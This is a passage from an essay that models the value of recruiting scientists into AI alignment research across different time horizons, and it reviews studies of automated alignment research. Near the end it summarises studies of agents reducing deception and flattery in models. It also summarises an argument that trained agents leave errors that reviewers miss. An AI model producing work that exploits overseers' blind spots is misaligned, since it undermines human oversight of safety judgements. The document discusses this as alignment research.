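| Mid-career professor | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.4 | 25 | 1.5 |
| Late-career advocate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Late-career founder of an institute | 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 8 | 2 |

The professor moves half of a small research group to alignment and keeps the rest on older projects. The advocate is a little more active in research than Hinton has been. The founder resembles Bengio but has an institute somewhat smaller than LawZero. The values of k are guesses based on the pivot penalty, and the founder has the lowest k because an institute can hire people who already know the field.

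With a 3-year horizon, the professor has 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 useful years, so

V = 0.1 × 0.5 × 6 × 1 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.27

Ten such approaches would produce one convert on average, and 2.7 researcher-years of work.

| Recruit | V with a 3-year horizon | V with a 15-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-career professor | 0.27 | 2.43 |
| Late-career advocate | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Late-career founder | 0.70 | 4.20 |

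The founder is worth the most and the advocate the least over either time horizon. A funder usually can't know in advance which of the two a famous scientist will become.

### The break-even chance of founding an institute

Suppose a late-career convert founds an institute with probability q and otherwise becomes an advocate. Approaching such a person is worth as much as approaching the professor when

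q = (V of professor − V of advocate) / (V of founder − V of advocate)

With a 3-year horizon this is (0.27 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or about 37%. With a 15-year horizon it is (2.43 − 0.10) / (4.20 − 0.10), or about 57%.

The real chance is hard to estimate from so few cases. Of the five older laureates who signed the Statement on AI Risk, only Bengio founded an institute for AI safety, a rate of 20%, which is below both thresholds. If we count only the two who clearly converted, Bengio and Hinton, the rate is 50%, which is between the thresholds. A funder can probably beat these averages by looking for scientists who, like Bengio in 2023, have a current research group and a technical idea close to their existing work.

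The chance of conversion, p, does not affect the break-even figure as long as it is the same for everyone. If famous scientists are half as likely to convert as professors, perhaps because many other people want their time, q has to be 76% to break even with a 3-year horizon. With a 15-year horizon, even a scientist who was certain to found an institute would be worth less than the professor.

A 10% chance of conversion is also generous for a stranger's email. Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to bring experienced machine-learning professionals into AI safety, held calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Arkose says it emailed 200 to 500 people a week and 2.3% responded. Of those who had a call, 78% said it accelerated their involvement in AI safety, but this is their own judgement, and acceleration could mean much less than conversion. If p were 0.01, every V in the table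 would be a tenth as large. Personal approaches, such as Jan Leike's to Aaronson, presumably work much better.

### Why the additional share matters so much

The founder's additional share of 0.5 means that half of the institute's alignment work would have happened anyway. If none of it would have, c rises to 1, the founder's V doubles, and the break-even chance falls to 18% with a 3-year horizon and 28% with a 15-year one. Whether a famous scientist is a better prospect than a professor can depend on this input alone.

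It is also the input a funder is least able to observe, because finding out what an institute's employees would otherwise have done is much harder than counting them. A researcher who leaves ordinary AI work to join LawZero adds to the number of people working on alignment, while one who leaves another safety organisation mostly moves existing work to a new employer. LawZero's links to Mila suggest that it can recruit people from ordinary AI work, though nobody seems to have counted them. Similarly, some of the money that a famous founder attracts might otherwise have paid for other alignment research.

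An error in c also matters more for a larger group. Raising c from 0.5 to 1 adds the work of ten people at the institute, but only one and a half in the professor's group, since half of that group stays on other subjects.

The professor's c of 1 is generous too, because some students would have entered alignment with a different supervisor. If it were 0.5, like the founder's, the break-even chance would be 17% or 27%. The 37% and 57% figures therefore depend on the assumption that professors recruit people who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field and that institutes often don't.

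### Why a short horizon erases the longer runway

The professor has 25 working years left and the late-career scientist has 8. With a 3-year horizon, neither can use more than 3, so the professor's extra 17 years add nothing.

| Horizon | Professor | Founder | Break-even chance of founding an institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.27 | 0.70 | 37% |
| 5 years | 0.63 | 2.10 | 28% |
| 8 years | 1.17 | 4.20 | 26% |
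| 15 years | 2.43 | 4.20 | 57% |
| 24 years | 4.05 | 4.20 | 96% |

The break-even chance falls until the horizon reaches about 8 years, then rises. Up to that point, a longer horizon helps the founder more, because the institute takes longer to start but has a much larger staff once it is running. After 8 years the founder has retired, and each further year adds only to the professor's total. A horizon of about 8 years therefore favours famous scientists most. If the horizon is shorter than about 2.2 years, the professor is worth more even if the founder's chance is 100%, because the institute has hardly opened.

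The lag also matters far more when time is short. Aaronson's was 5 or 40 months, depending on which result counts. With a 3-year horizon, the approach to the professor in the example would be worth 0.47 if the lag were 5 months and nothing if it were 40. With a 15-year horizon, it would be worth 2.63 or 2.10, so the longer lag reduces the value by only about a fifth.

Some advocates of recruiting experienced people expect a much shorter lag. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests that mid-career professionals could learn what they need about AI safety in about a week of reading and a weekend workshop. But it is mostly about communications, operations and management, where people can use the skills they already have, whereas a scientist also has to find a research problem.

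A two-year wait for a suitable grant could slow the professor down further. Perhaps only a fifth of the group would then be working on alignment in the third year, and with a 3-year horizon the approach would be worth about 0.07 instead of 0.27. A funder who thinks time is short should therefore offer money that professors can spend immediately.

### How long human research will matter

Even a 3-year horizon is longer than one leading AI company hopes to take to automate research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had, by its own measurements, an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says such a system could also do alignment research.

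If human alignment research stopped mattering in March 2028, 17 months after October 2026, all three recruits in the example would contribute nothing, because even the shortest lag is 18 months.

There are good reasons to expect a longer horizon. The date is a company's target, and people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning is a minimal share of its coding agents' output. On tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours, over half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention.

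Automation is more advanced for alignment problems that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, to reduce in small language models. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results. The methods also had to leave the model's general abilities largely intact.

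For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150.

This comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the people couldn't, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. They also limit their claim to faults that existing tests can measure, and note that new or rare faults may have no test. Still, the study suggests that a recruit who spends the next few years reducing well-known faults on standard tests could soon be competing with much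 cheaper agents.

The most detailed case that people will be needed for longer comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks with clear standards of success, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks without them, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a powerful AI is safe. Human judgement of fuzzy questions like this is often wrong in systematic ways.

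Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation could make these mistakes harder to catch even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Later experiments would reveal the errors in most sciences, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed them.

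This argument implies that human researchers will have more to do, but it doesn't show that they will do it well. People have the same trouble with fuzzy tasks, which is why Bowkis and colleagues want better ways to train agents for such tasks.

Forecasts of AI in general give a much longer horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

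A horizon that ended in 2050 would last 24 years, long enough for the professor to almost match the founder. But 2050 is probably too late for this purpose. The survey's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could take over most alignment research while still falling short in other jobs.

The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. AI could handle tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by a group that models the automation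 of coding, moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier.

A funder who is unsure how much time is left should average the values of V rather than the break-even chances. If horizons of 3 and 15 years are equally likely, the professor is worth 1.35 and the founder 2.45, and the break-even chance is 54%, close to the 15-year figure because most of the expected work gets done in the 15-year case. But a year of research might be worth more if little time is left, since fewer people will have worked on the problem before it becomes dangerous. If it were worth ten times as much in the 3-year case, the break-even chance would be 44%.

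### What automation does to the value of a group

The horizon will probably end gradually. Agents will take over some tasks years before others, and this could change which recruits are useful even while people still matter.

Much of a mid-career professor's advantage comes from having students who can write code and run experiments. AI agents already do a lot of this work. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. If a late-career recruit in Hinton's position could direct agents instead of students, having no group would be much less of a disadvantage.

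The judgement to choose problems and recognise misleading results would remain scarce. Experienced scientists may have more of it, but they acquired it in other fields, and Yudkowsky's doubt that outsiders can tell good alignment work from bad applies to them too. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is also weak evidence for caution, because guidance from people who already worked in AI safety didn't help the agents. However, it tested only problems with clear scores, where judgement matters least.

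### Existing professors or new researchers

When time is short, recruiting existing professors has a clear advantage over training new ones, because a tenured professor already has the job and the students. Someone who starts a PhD now will typically need 10 to 15 years to finish it, work as a postdoc and get tenure. With a 3-year horizon, they will not run a group in time to matter. With a 15-year horizon, they may run one for only a few years.

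*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, written in early 2025, applies similar reasoning to student organisations. It argues that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote jobs, so field-building has a deadline. It therefore advises organisers to focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, and to approach professors in relevant fields, in person if they don't answer email.

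One reader objected that people with little experience have often produced some of the best work in AI safety, and that undergraduates may be more promising than graduate students over two years. The formula gives this objection some support, because a student can do useful research without ever becoming a professor. With a 3-year horizon, a new recruit who works alone on alignment full-time and becomes useful after one year would contribute 2 researcher-years, compared with 2.7 for a professor who had already converted. If students are even slightly easier to convert, approaching them could be worth more. With a 15-year horizon, the professor's lead grows, with 24.3 researcher-years compared with the recruit's 14.

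Students have also been an important source of recruits. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving, reports a 2023 survey of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. A quarter named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers, more than named any other influence. Respondents came partly through organisations that recruit people into the field, and the results mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when the field was smaller. The survey can't show whether the same effort spent on professors would have achieved more.

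Having little time left is therefore a strong reason not to train new professors, but only a weak reason to prefer existing professors to students who could start research soon.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out public advocacy. With a 3-year horizon, it values approaching someone like Hinton at 0.02 researcher-years, and the figure would be the same even if his warnings led to an effective law.

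The comparison also counts every researcher-year as equally valuable, although a single breakthrough might matter more than decades of ordinary work. It leaves out the risk of committing a whole institute to one idea, as Bengio has, although professors with small separate projects might lack the money to test an ambitious idea properly.

The comparison also omits the cost of approaching researchers. In a request for funding, Arkose put its total cost at around $1,000 per call. If one call in ten led to a conversion, each convert would cost $10,000, and if one in a hundred did, $100,000. Both sums are small compared with the cost of the research that follows. Twenty researchers at $200,000 each would cost an institute $4 million a year, while a professor's university and existing grants may already pay for much of the group. A comparison per dollar would therefore favour the professor more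 than the table does.

Finally, V can never be negative, but poor research can do harm. Five safety tests might each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system. All five would pass it once in 100,000 times if their errors were independent, but they could all pass it one time in ten if they shared the same flaw. Established scientists who misjudge such evidence might make a company or government too confident, and their reputations could make the mistake harder to challenge. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* acknowledges that recruitment can empower people who make the field worse, though it judges past recruitment to have been very positive overall.
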